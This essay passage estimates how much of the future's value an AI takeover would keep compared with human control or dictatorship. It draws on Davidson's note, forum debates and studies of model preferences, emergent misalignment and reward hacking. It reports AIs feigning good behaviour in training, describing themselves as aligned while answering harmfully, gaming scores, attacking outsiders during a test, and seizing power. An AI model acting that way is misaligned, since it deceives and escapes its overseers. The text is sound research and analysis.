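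A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *P utopia is more important than P doom* suggested that an AI with partly utilitarian values could easily be about half as valuable as a fully utilitarian one. This AI would make decisions like a parliament in which utilitarianism has more than 10% of the seats. It might devote half the accessible universe to utilitarian ends, the other half to some other scope-sensitive value, and a few planets to ordinary human wants. If its other values were all easy to satisfy, the commenter thought, even 5% of the seats might be enough to achieve more than half of the value possible by utilitarian standards.

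Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed. He expected an AI that optimised for anything other than utility to produce orders of magnitude less utility than one that optimised for it. The post's writer agreed at first, calculating that filling space with 10 billion happy humans per star would produce about 10¹⁵ times less utility than using every joule for positive experiences. The commenter replied that this described an AI with almost no utilitarian values. The post's writer conceded the point, and Stein-Perlman granted that an AI that really split the universe in two would be about half as good. But he thought such an AI was unlikely, because he didn't expect a superintelligence to spread significant resources across different aims.

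He also doubted that those with easily satisfied values would so readily accept a small share of resources. If Alice is scope-sensitive, Bob isn't, and they have equal power, Bob might still demand half the resources, even though he could be happy with much less. This could happen in a deal between humans too, so it also weakens Greenblatt's example. But losing half the resources would only halve the value a utilitarian could get, which is a small loss compared with most of the differences in this debate.

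The participants were discussing AIs that developers had deliberately given mixed values. To apply the estimate to a takeover, we have to suppose that a misaligned AI ends up with some utilitarian values by accident and that its other wants are modest. If that AI achieved half of what was possible, its future would be worth about seven times as much as a human-controlled future that achieved 7.5%, the middle of MacAskill's range. (His estimate doesn't assume that utilitarianism is correct, so the comparison is rough.) If there were a 10% chance that the AI would be like this, and its future would otherwise be worthless, *r* would be about two thirds. At a 1% chance, it would be about 0.07.

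An AI with modest wants and no utilitarian values would leave most galaxies empty. If it let surviving humans have them, humans would control most of the resources, so this would not count as AI takeover in the sense used here. If the AI instead wanted ever more of something such as paperclips, the last galaxy would be worth as much to it as the first. It would then have no galaxies it would give up for little in return, and any utilitarian values it also had would get only their own share of the resources.

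*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that AIs will quite plausibly develop unintended wants that take little to satisfy. It proposes that developers consider satisfying these wants, provided the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, because refusing needlessly turns a cooperative AI into an adversary. If this worked, AIs with modest wants would have little reason to seize power. The AIs that seized it anyway would more often be those that always wanted more, which leave the least room for compromise. This is an inference, but it suggests that we shouldn't estimate *A* from what AIs in general would want.

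### What a low value for human control does to the comparison

A takeover loses (1 − *r*)*H*, so for any given *r*, the loss is proportional to *H*. If *r* is 0.1, a takeover loses 81% of the value of the best feasible future when *H* is 0.9, but only 9% when *H* is 0.1. MacAskill uses this to compare preventing extinction and takeover with improving the futures that avoid both. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding both, and the future is then worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing the remaining risk would gain 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much, though he thinks this is probably the harder task. His calculation counts takeover as worth nothing. If the whole 20% risk came from takeover and *r* were one half, removing it would gain only 1%.

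A low *H* does not determine *r*. If humans score 50% on each of five factors and an AI scores 25% on each, human control achieves about 3% of what is possible, the AI achieves about 0.1%, and *r* is about 0.03. If the AI matches humans on four factors and does half as well on the fifth, *r* is one half. If the AI creates no conscious minds, *r* is zero for a hedonist, however badly humans do. If humans make mistakes that an AI wouldn't, such as preserving half the galaxies as wilderness, *r* is higher.

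MacAskill's range could also be the average of a 7.5% chance of achieving all possible value and a 92.5% chance of achieving none. The typical human future would then be as worthless as a universe of paperclips, and *r* would depend entirely on whether an AI had a similar chance of doing extremely well.

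## The case that it depends on which humans are in control

Greenblatt's altruists can buy computation only if they own something. If one person owned everything, nobody else could buy anything, and nearly all the value of the future would depend on what that person wanted. *H* is an average that includes futures ruled by such a person, and those futures might be worth less than *A*.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do the same. In this research note, which he describes as rough, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He published it in January 2025 and leans the same way in the May revision. He judges outcomes by ordinary human moral standards, not by total utilitarianism, so some of his reasons matter more to a utilitarian than others.

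Davidson thinks a future controlled by a misaligned AI probably has a higher expected value than one ruled by a single person or a small group. Both could still be worth far less than what a free and peaceful humanity would achieve.

### What evolution and training reward

Davidson begins by comparing typical humans with typical AIs. Humans fall well short of their own moral standards, he says, while the AI systems of early 2025 struck him as patient, honest and kind. He thinks we should expect this difference, given how each came about. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Growing up in a society also rewards selfishness, though less, because other people punish bad behaviour when they notice it, but they can't read thoughts or watch everyone all the time. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely during training, and they devote a lot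 of that training to rewarding good behaviour.

This argument has a gap, because developers reward what an AI does and can't directly reward its motives. In his LessWrong post *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson wrote that developers only ever reward AIs for being nice, but in the revised note he changed this to appearing nice. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI smart enough to take over would behave as well as it could during training whatever its goals were, so developers couldn't tell from its behavior whether it was kind or only waiting for a chance to take over. People also behave better when others are watching, but history contains many examples of what people do once they have power, and there are none yet for AIs.

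Davidson warns against assuming that future AIs will resemble current ones. Because developers are running out of internet text, he expects them to train AIs mostly on tasks such as programming, with software scoring the results. This rewards drives that make an AI productive, such as a desire for steady progress and a reluctance to do anything the task doesn't require. An AI with mainly these drives might use the universe for something almost worthless. But Davidson expects developers to include some training in kindness and honesty, so he thinks the resulting AI could waste much of the future and still create a lot of value.

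The mix would vary by occupation. An AI counsellor would probably get a lot of training in kindness, while an AI warehouse manager might get very little. Davidson suggests using a simulated company to train AIs that write software, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be scored on how they treated them. If he is right, *A* depends on which AI takes over, much as *D* depends on which human does.

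### Why typical humans and AIs are the wrong ones to compare

Most people would not overthrow their government even if they could, and developers hope the same will be true of most AIs. *A* and *D* therefore depend on the unusual AIs and people that would seize power. Those AIs and people could rank differently from typical ones.

Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves, one for humans and one for AIs, showing how good their values might be. The AI curve has a higher average because he expects AIs to be nicer, and it is wider because we know much less about what future AIs will value. A vertical line marks how bad the values of a human or an AI must be before they seize power. The AI curve extends further past this line toward bad values, so the AIs that seize power can be worse on average than the humans who do, even though AIs in general are better.

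Some illustrative numbers, which aren't Davidson's, show how this works. Suppose the goodness of values follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for AIs. Suppose also that only those below −1 seize power, which is about 16% of humans and 23% of AIs. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average of everything below a cutoff *t* is

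*μ* − *σ* × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. For humans, *z* is −1, the fraction is about 1.53, and the average is about −1.5. For AIs, *z* is −0.75, the fraction is about 1.33, and the average is 0.5 − 2 × 1.33, or about −2.2. The AIs' average was 0.5 higher than the humans' before selection and is about 0.6 lower after it.

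But Davidson argues that anyone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want power, however good the outcomes they prefer. He says most people don't seize power because they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. The equivalent in an AI is corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values. Corrigibility may even be hard to train for reasons that don't apply to good values.

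The model can include this by giving every human and AI a score for cooperativeness and assuming that only those more than one standard deviation below average seize power. Their cooperativeness is on average 1.53 standard deviations below the mean. If cooperativeness has a correlation of 0.3 with goodness of values, their values are on average 0.3 × 1.53, or 0.46, standard deviations below the mean. The average score for values is then −0.46 for humans and 0.5 − 2 × 0.46, or about −0.42, for AIs, so the two are almost equal.

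| Who seizes power | Average human | Average AI |
|---|---|---|
| Those with values below −1 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| The least cooperative, correlation 0.3 for both | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| The least cooperative, correlation 0.6 for humans and 0.3 for AIs | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| The least cooperative, correlation 0.6 for both | −0.92 | −1.33 |

The third row fits Davidson's view best, because he thinks the people most willing to seize power tend to be bad in other ways too. But nobody has measured these correlations, and the order reverses again if the correlation is also 0.6 for AIs. Someone who thinks good values and corrigibility come from the same training, and so fail together, should expect the last row.

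The averages could also mislead a utilitarian, for whom a small chance of an excellent future may outweigh everything else. If only values above 2 lead to a future worth much, then in the second row of the table about 10% of the AIs that seize power pass this mark, but only 0.5% of the humans do. The wide AI curve, which counted heavily against AIs in the first row, now favours them. But the curve is wide because we don't know what AIs would value, and that is a poor reason to believe that one AI usurper in ten would be morally better than about 98% of humans.

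### What sort of person would do it

Davidson expects anyone who seized the world to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. He also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or to want revenge. An AI with alien values might use up the galaxies without producing anything good, but it would have no reason to be cruel. If so, the worst AI values would lead to a future worth about nothing, while the worst human values would lead to one worth less than nothing.

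However, much of the harm dictators do helps them stay in power. Davidson notes that a ruler with vast wealth and no possible rivals would have less reason to mistreat anybody. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point and adds that some people might take power reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI. 80,000 Hours doesn't find either reason for hope very convincing. Even if the first is right, it mostly concerns how the ruler would treat people on Earth, and a secure and harmless ruler might do nothing with the other galaxies.

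Davidson gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI capable of seizing the world would have to be extremely smart, so he expects it to avoid disastrous errors that a human might make in dealing with threats, binding commitments or dangerous new technologies. But he concedes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, and anyone who conquers the world with AI will have excellent advice. Competence therefore favours the AI only to the extent that a human ruler would ignore that advice, perhaps out of vanity.

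The kind of person who ends up in charge also depends on how they gain power. One commenter on the LessWrong version considered a company that builds a very capable AI but fails to keep it from being stolen. People able and willing to steal from a large company or the US government would then control the AI, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. If security is good, the people in control are likely to be much better, but any AI that takes over will still be one that was willing to scheme against humans.

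### What critics said about the comparison

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied under the LessWrong version that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected alignment to be hard because of training that rewards results. Davidson asked whether that would affect only how likely a takeover was, since the note was about how bad a takeover would be. Hubinger answered that it would affect both.

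His answer points to a selection effect that the bell curves leave out. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AIs take over in 5% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones. If an AI has taken over, there is a 91% chance that alignment was hard. If the AI's future is worth 0.5 when alignment is easy and 0.02 when it is hard, *A* is about 0.06, although the simple average is 0.26. These numbers are invented too, but the effect is a serious problem for anyone who estimates *A* from AIs that seem well behaved. Takeover is unlikely if such AIs are typical, so a takeover would mean they probably weren't.

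Another commenter thought that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare only worlds where developers narrowly fail with worlds where they narrowly succeed. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so *A* could be low on average but fairly high in the cases where extra work would have made the difference.

In a separate dispute about extinction, one critic argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while a misaligned AI has unpredictable goals, many of which would lead to extinction. Someone replied that no human has ever had enough power for us to know. Hitler, they argued, needed other people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with a machine. The critic thought even a dictator would want other people around, whether as friends or as frightened subjects,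 since most human desires beyond the physical ones involve other people. The reply was that AIs could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, so a dictator might prefer their company.

A total utilitarian would judge a dictator's future mainly by how many minds he created and how happy they were. The solar system could hold all the companions or subjects he could ever meet, so wanting them would give him little reason to fill the galaxies with minds.

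Others argued that humanity could recover more easily from a human dictator, who might die or change his mind, than from a misaligned AI. Davidson replied that a human who had seized power would ask his AI how to keep it. 80,000 Hours expects AI to make such a regime unusually durable. Strikes don't work if nobody needs human workers. A world government has no foreign enemies, and AIs could go on enforcing a dictator's values after his death.

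Not every reader thought the note supported its conclusion. One wrote that its arguments left him thinking human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. Another thought the community had neglected the wider question of whether a typical future under human control would be good, and wasn't confident that a future controlled by the US government would be good.

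### How rule by a few differs from broad human control

Under broad human control, a few altruists can achieve a lot through trade. Under a dictator, having one utilitarian in every ten people helps only if the dictator is one of them or chooses to listen to them. If the people who seize power are less altruistic than average, the chance that the dictator is a utilitarian is lower than one in ten.

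The difference would be smaller if people tended to reach the same moral conclusions. Forethought notes that if most people with power would work out what is good and want to pursue it, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of leading to a mostly-great future. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to largely agree, which therefore raises *D* as well as the value of broad control. But the dictator would have to be willing to reflect. 80,000 Hours worries that a small group might impose its present views without questioning them, as if the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent. When power is spread widely, somebody is more likely to reflect, and disagreement may prompt others to do the same.

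People disagree about where reflection would lead a dictator. A contributor quoted in the LessWrong discussion *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* expected most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism. A critic there thought this was far too specific to be likely. Another view in the discussion is that an average person's values would do good for people, animals and conscious AIs even if they never changed. These views are weak evidence about *D*, because someone who seized the world would not be an average person.

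In another discussion, *Alignment to evil*, one participant hoped that a dictator would come to care about more beings by talking to his superintelligent AI. Someone replied that the dictator might instead merge with the AI or make himself immune to moral arguments. He might also kill everyone else before he changed his mind, or come to care about fewer beings over time.

Even for a utilitarian, sharing power among more people isn't always better. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* says that a wider range of values among powerful people makes trade possible and plausibly improves reflection, but also makes conflict more likely. A lone dictator, like a lone AI, faces no threat from rivals on Earth. The post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* argues that giving very powerful AI to most of humanity could be more dangerous than restricting it, because someone vicious would be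 more likely to have it. Preventing disaster might then require watching everyone, which would concentrate power again. Broad human control may therefore require many people to share decisions about powerful AI, rather than each having their own AI.

Let *B* be the expected value of the future under broad human control, and *w* the chance that human control turns out to be rule by a few. Then

*H* = *wD* + (1 − *w*)*B*

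Suppose *B* is 1, *D* is 0.2 and *A* is 0.25, so that Davidson is right. The table shows *r* for different values of *w*.

| Chance of rule by a few, if humans keep control | *H* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.89 |

On these numbers, AI takeover is better than human control in expectation only if *w* is above about 94%. Someone could therefore accept Davidson's conclusion and still think AI takeover would lose most of the future's value. But someone who also thought a dictatorship was likely couldn't use Greenblatt's estimates unchanged.

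### Whether a coup is a tenth as bad

In April 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country, and then possibly the world. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, Davidson repeated that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI takeover. He added that even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad, the case for working to prevent it is strong because so few people do.

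A commenter objected that the second claim could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would lose all of it, and a human takeover would prevent an AI one. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 20%, the expected loss is 20% without the human takeover and 10% with it, so the human takeover is better in expectation.

A coup that rules out AI takeover raises expected value only if the chance of AI takeover is greater than (*B* − *D*)/(*B* − *A*). With the commenter's numbers, this threshold is 10%. With *D* at 0.2 and *A* at 0.25, it is more than 100%, so no risk of AI takeover would be high enough to justify the coup. The commenter's argument works only if *D* is about 0.9, which is hard to believe on a scope-sensitive view unless moral convergence is strong enough to affect even people who stage coups.

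A commenter in the same discussion questioned whether a coup would do much to prevent AI takeover. Someone who used AIs to seize power would have to trust them, because most people would oppose him and he couldn't easily use people to keep the AIs in check. Misaligned AIs could then very easily take power for themselves. If they handed it to him instead, alignment was probably going well, and AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway. Another commenter doubted that a handover would suggest this, because a misaligned AI might find a human leader useful for a while and get rid of him later. His values would then make little difference to the long-term future.

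## What values an AI that seized power would have

If an AI seized power, nearly everything would depend on what it wanted, as with a dictator. *A* therefore depends mainly on *y*, the share of resources the AI would devote to deliberately creating value. People predict the AI's values partly from how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave now, and their predictions lead to very different estimates of *r*.

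### Four predictions

Barnett expects the AI to have near-human values, because AIs learn from human text. Like people, such an AI would use most of the galaxies for its own projects and some for the welfare of others. Its share, *y*, would then be close to the human share, *x*. But people may change their values a lot before they settle the galaxies. Suppose reflection would raise the human share from 3% to 50%, in line with Greenblatt's hopes. An AI that learned human values from today's writing and never revised them would stay at 3%. Even if it created welfare as efficiently as humans, *r* would be only 0.06.

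Davidson thinks an AI could keep most of the values its developers trained into it and lack only restraint about seeking power. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, honest and kind to their users, who already exist. An AI with these values might look after ten billion people very well but leave the galaxies unused because nobody had asked it to use them. A total utilitarian would consider nearly all of the future's potential value lost. But the AI might instead decide that more happy beings would be better, and create them. Because it would have few selfish wants, it could devote a larger share of resources to welfare than humans would.

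Others expect the AI to keep goals it learned from the software-scored tasks that Davidson thinks will dominate training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AIs that want whatever helped them succeed in training, such as a high reward on the current task or being the system that the company deploys. An AI that wanted only a perfect score could maintain that score forever on a single computer, and would need the galaxies only to protect it. An AI that wanted to finish jobs might run an enormous economy of tasks that benefited nobody. In both cases *y* is zero, unless high scores feel good to the AI.

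Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be alien to people and only loosely related to its training, much as people's taste for sucralose is only loosely related to the reproduction that evolution selected for. An AI that always wanted more of some strange object would use every galaxy it could reach. Its *y* would be zero, so any value it created would be incidental.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on which prediction is right. The probabilities are for an AI that has already taken over.

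| The AI's values | Value of its future, if human control is worth 1 | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-human | 0.8 | 40% | 5% |
| Trained in, but without restraint about power | 0.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Left over from scored tasks | 0.02 | 20% | 50% |
| Alien | 0.02 | 10% | 35% |
| **Resulting *r*** | | **0.48** | **0.11** |

Even for the pessimist, most of *r* comes from near-human and trained-in values, which the pessimist gives a combined probability of only 15%. Evidence about AI values therefore matters mostly to the extent that it changes the probability of these two kinds.

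### What models say they prefer

One way to find out what a model values is to ask it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the AI receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every event a utility with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* was as close as possible to

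Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve.

Utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. No set of utilities would predict the choices of a model that answered at random. In the largest models, the chance that three preferences formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

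More capable models also had more similar preferences, probably because developers train them on overlapping data. Since people wrote most of that data, this is some evidence that AI values would be close to human ones. But models can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and Mazeika and colleagues found some preferences that few people would endorse. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans.

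Larger models strongly disliked outcomes that gave them coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. If most AIs share this aversion, one that seized power would be unusual. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences were reversed, which suggests that an AI in control might try to keep its existing values.

For a utilitarian, the shape of these preferences matters more than the exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* units of a good, often very closely. On this curve, saving 1,000 lives instead of 100 adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of 10, whereas a total utilitarian would say it adds ten times as much.

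An AI that valued many goods in this way and added up the results would do best by giving each good a share of its resources equal to that good's *a* divided by the sum of all the *a*'s. If the happiness of others had 5% of the total weight, it would get 5% of the galaxies, a larger share than the median American household now gives away. Such an AI would divide its resources among different aims, which Stein-Perlman doubted a superintelligence would do.

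However, such an AI would gain relatively little by seizing power. If 10³⁰ units of resources are available and one unit has zero utility, a millionth of them would give the AI 80% of the utility of having them all. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would gain far more, so it would be more likely to try. It is also uncertain whether a curve fitted to survey answers about saving lives describes what a model would do with the resources of whole galaxies.

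### How stable the answers are

The size of the measured preferences depends heavily on wording. One critic reran the experiment on lives in different countries and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about six American lives. When the question stated that the people in the option not chosen would die, the figure fell to 1.7. The critic thought the original wording had led models to pick the more welcome piece of news rather than choose whom to save.

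The critic also found that a smaller version of GPT-4o valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may not have understood that "you" meant an AI, which could explain some of the apparent selfishness. The paper's first author replied that the original wording was deliberate, and that a different wording describes a different state of the world. But he agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

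A model's moral choices also depend partly on the language of the question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 moral dilemmas to eight models, 40 times each. Translating the dilemmas into English reversed two to six of a model's 18 choices. Some differences between models were more consistent. For example, Anthropic's Opus had less extreme preferences than its smaller model Haiku in both languages.

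There are still good reasons to force a choice. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, notes that developers train models to avoid value judgments, and that making them choose between two options gets around this. But a consistent answer may reveal very little about a model's values. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined how models choose among equally good answers to requests such as naming a child. They considered 29 features of the answers, including length, alphabetical order and vowels, and found strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them.

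As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, training can produce tastes no one intended, and an AI's preference for certain names shows this. But most such preferences probably only break ties, so even if an AI shows them consistently, we can't infer that it would sacrifice other goals for them. People also like some names for their sound, and nobody expects them to devote vast resources to that preference.

### How a little training can change a model

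Developers shape a model's character partly by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that this fine-tuning made the model imitate a malicious character. If so, a mistake in training could produce an AI with something like human malice, and the future it created might be worse than an empty universe.

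Later experiments cast doubt on the idea of a single malicious character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example and tested each copy on 350 questions. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled.

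| Training examples | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten attempts | Which AI the model said it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | The misaligned one, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | The aligned one, every time |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | The aligned one, every time |
| Bad security advice | 97% | The aligned one, every time |

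The copy trained on insecure code also usually failed to identify its very harmful answers as its own, so anyone relying on its description of itself would have thought it safe. When asked which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when that answer was very harmful.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that training on bad examples doesn't switch a model to an evil character. They studied twelve combinations of model and training data, using 822 questions drawn from real chatbot conversations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each question was to those of the training examples. The further away a question was, the less evil the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.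 Presenting the same content as code instead of advice also made the effect much weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear.

Deciding what to do with a galaxy is unlike anything in the training data. If bad examples have less influence on situations that resemble them less, they might have little effect on that decision. But Li and colleagues tested only questions that people ask chatbots, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for a decision so different from those.

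### What models take from human characters

The characters an AI learned about from human writing might determine what it would do with galaxies, even if narrow training doesn't. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write stories about people and then tested the models in ordinary conversation. In some stories, a helpful character's body language, but not their words, suggested that they liked or disliked spreadsheets. Before fine-tuning, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after training on stories about characters who liked spreadsheets and fell to 16% after training on stories about characters who disliked them.

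Barnett had conceded that an AI could understand human preferences without adopting them. Here, a model adopted preferences that were only implicit in the stories. This supports his prediction and counts against treating an AI's values as a random draw, as Shah's toy model does. However, the model gave up nothing by avoiding a spreadsheet, and a preference between two tasks is much weaker than a motive to use a galaxy in a particular way.

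Which people the AI would resemble also matters. The models in *Story Imprinting* picked up traits mostly from characters similar to themselves. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. But an AI capable of taking over might see itself as a superhuman AI rather than a helpful assistant. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Hubinger's warning that what models learn from human writing about superhuman AIs appears to be far more negative.

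A few bad training examples can be enough to make a model give harmful advice. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user was polite, so a test with only polite users would have missed the problem.

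In another experiment, characters in the stories argued either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt, linked the characters to elite or less prestigious universities. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then favoured future generations.

| Stories used for training | Open questions | Choices between charities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
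| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Incidental details such as sweatshirts doubled the share of future-focused answers to open questions. After training on stories that gave neither side an advantage, the model's choices between charities changed even more and became strongly future-focused, but its answers to open questions barely changed. Neither measure shows that the model would want to create happy minds, since someone can want to protect future generations without wanting them to be larger.

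### Goals that come from being scored

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current AIs routinely do things nobody intended in order to score well, such as playing down problems in their work. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that rewarding this kind of cheating could lead to broad misalignment. Standard alignment training then made the model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but the model remained misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent. If this is typical, we can't infer much from how kind an AI is in chat, because it would be acting as an agent if it seized power.

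MacDiarmid and colleagues removed the wider misalignment by training the model on documents that separated cheating from bad behaviour in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a similar remedy, using about 56,000 documents that described cheating as compatible with good values, but the model still became more widely misaligned after it learned to cheat. Nobody can yet reliably predict which other values a model will acquire when training rewards it for cheating.

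In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had attacked an outside company during a test of hacking ability. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly driven to understand how the test was scored. This fits the prediction that AIs will have goals left over from scored tasks, and shows that such goals can lead AIs to harm outsiders. But an AI with any long-term aim might also want to know how its developers were scoring it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what the agents ultimately wanted, and even weaker evidence about what they would do if they controlled galaxies.

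Redwood Research thinks many AIs with score-related goals could be satisfied with few resources. A copy of such an AI that cared only about its own current task would have little loyalty to other copies and might readily report them. But a sufficiently capable AI might still take over if that were the most reliable way to get even the modest thing it wanted.

The danger most relevant to *A* is that one copy of an AI might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by accident, and spread it to other copies through shared memory or further training. The AIs that controlled the future would then have the values of one unusual copy. We could measure the values of typical copies perfectly and still learn almost nothing about *A*.

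### From current models to an AI that could take over

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that AIs will be misaligned enough to disempower humanity. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model's answer was no, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. He cites this as evidence that language models understand morality well enough not to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm.

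GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands the moral objection, but poor evidence of how an AI with real power would act. The Qwen model trained on insecure code always described itself as aligned, and an AI planning a takeover would probably give the same answer as GPT-4o.

Thorstad's main argument is that having a use for power doesn't imply a willingness to seize it. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He says an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to make people drink more of it. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else enough to outweigh that concern.

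An AI would probably use the galaxies differently in these two cases. One that cared too little about human disempowerment might otherwise have ordinary values, as Davidson suggests, and might want only a modest amount of anything. One that took over because it overwhelmingly wanted something would more likely want enormous quantities of it. The future it created could be excellent if it wanted happy minds, but nearly worthless if it wanted almost anything else. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments fail to show that AIs will be misaligned to either degree. If he is right, a takeover would be even stronger evidence that the AI behind it was unusual.

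Further training could also change an AI's values before it could take over. GPT-4.1's preference between charities changed sharply after training on only 6,000 stories. A future system would go through much more training, probably including long tasks with measurable results, so developers may deliberately or accidentally train away the values found in a survey of today's models.

An AI's values could change through reflection even without more training. Redwood Research gives two reasons why score-related goals might not last. First, short-term goals give an AI little reason to preserve them, so even a weak long-term goal could eventually replace them. Second, concepts like reward make little sense outside training, so it isn't obvious what an AI that wanted a high reward would do once it controlled its own scoring and the resources of space.

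If an AI that seized power cared mainly about its score, its weaker desires could determine how it used almost all of its resources. Suppose 95% of its concern is for its score, 4% is for some alien project and 1% is for the welfare of others. Once it controlled its own scoring, it could satisfy the 95% with very few resources. If it divided the rest in proportion to its other two concerns, a fifth of the galaxies would go to the welfare of others. If it gave the rest to the stronger of the two, none would. Tests that detected only the AI's concern for its score could not show which outcome to expect.

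Every experiment described here studied AI systems under human control. Even a stable preference in such a system might depend on its having users to help, tests to pass or developers who could retrain it. An AI that had taken over would no longer need any of these, and no experiment has yet shown what it would want.

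## Whether the minds in an AI-run future would be conscious and well off

For a hedonistic utilitarian, *A* depends on the probability that an AI that took over would create conscious minds and on how those minds would feel. Such minds could make the AI's future very valuable if they were happy, or worse than an empty universe if they suffered.

### How rare consciousness is

Barnett suspects that people dismiss AI futures partly because they think consciousness is rare and special, and would hardly ever arise unless humans set out to produce it. His main counterexample is the octopus. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, some 530 million years ago, and the two nervous systems share almost no structures. If consciousness evolved separately in both lineages, Barnett argues,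 sophisticated minds probably tend to acquire it. AIs that have to cope with complex physical environments might acquire it for the same reasons that animals did.

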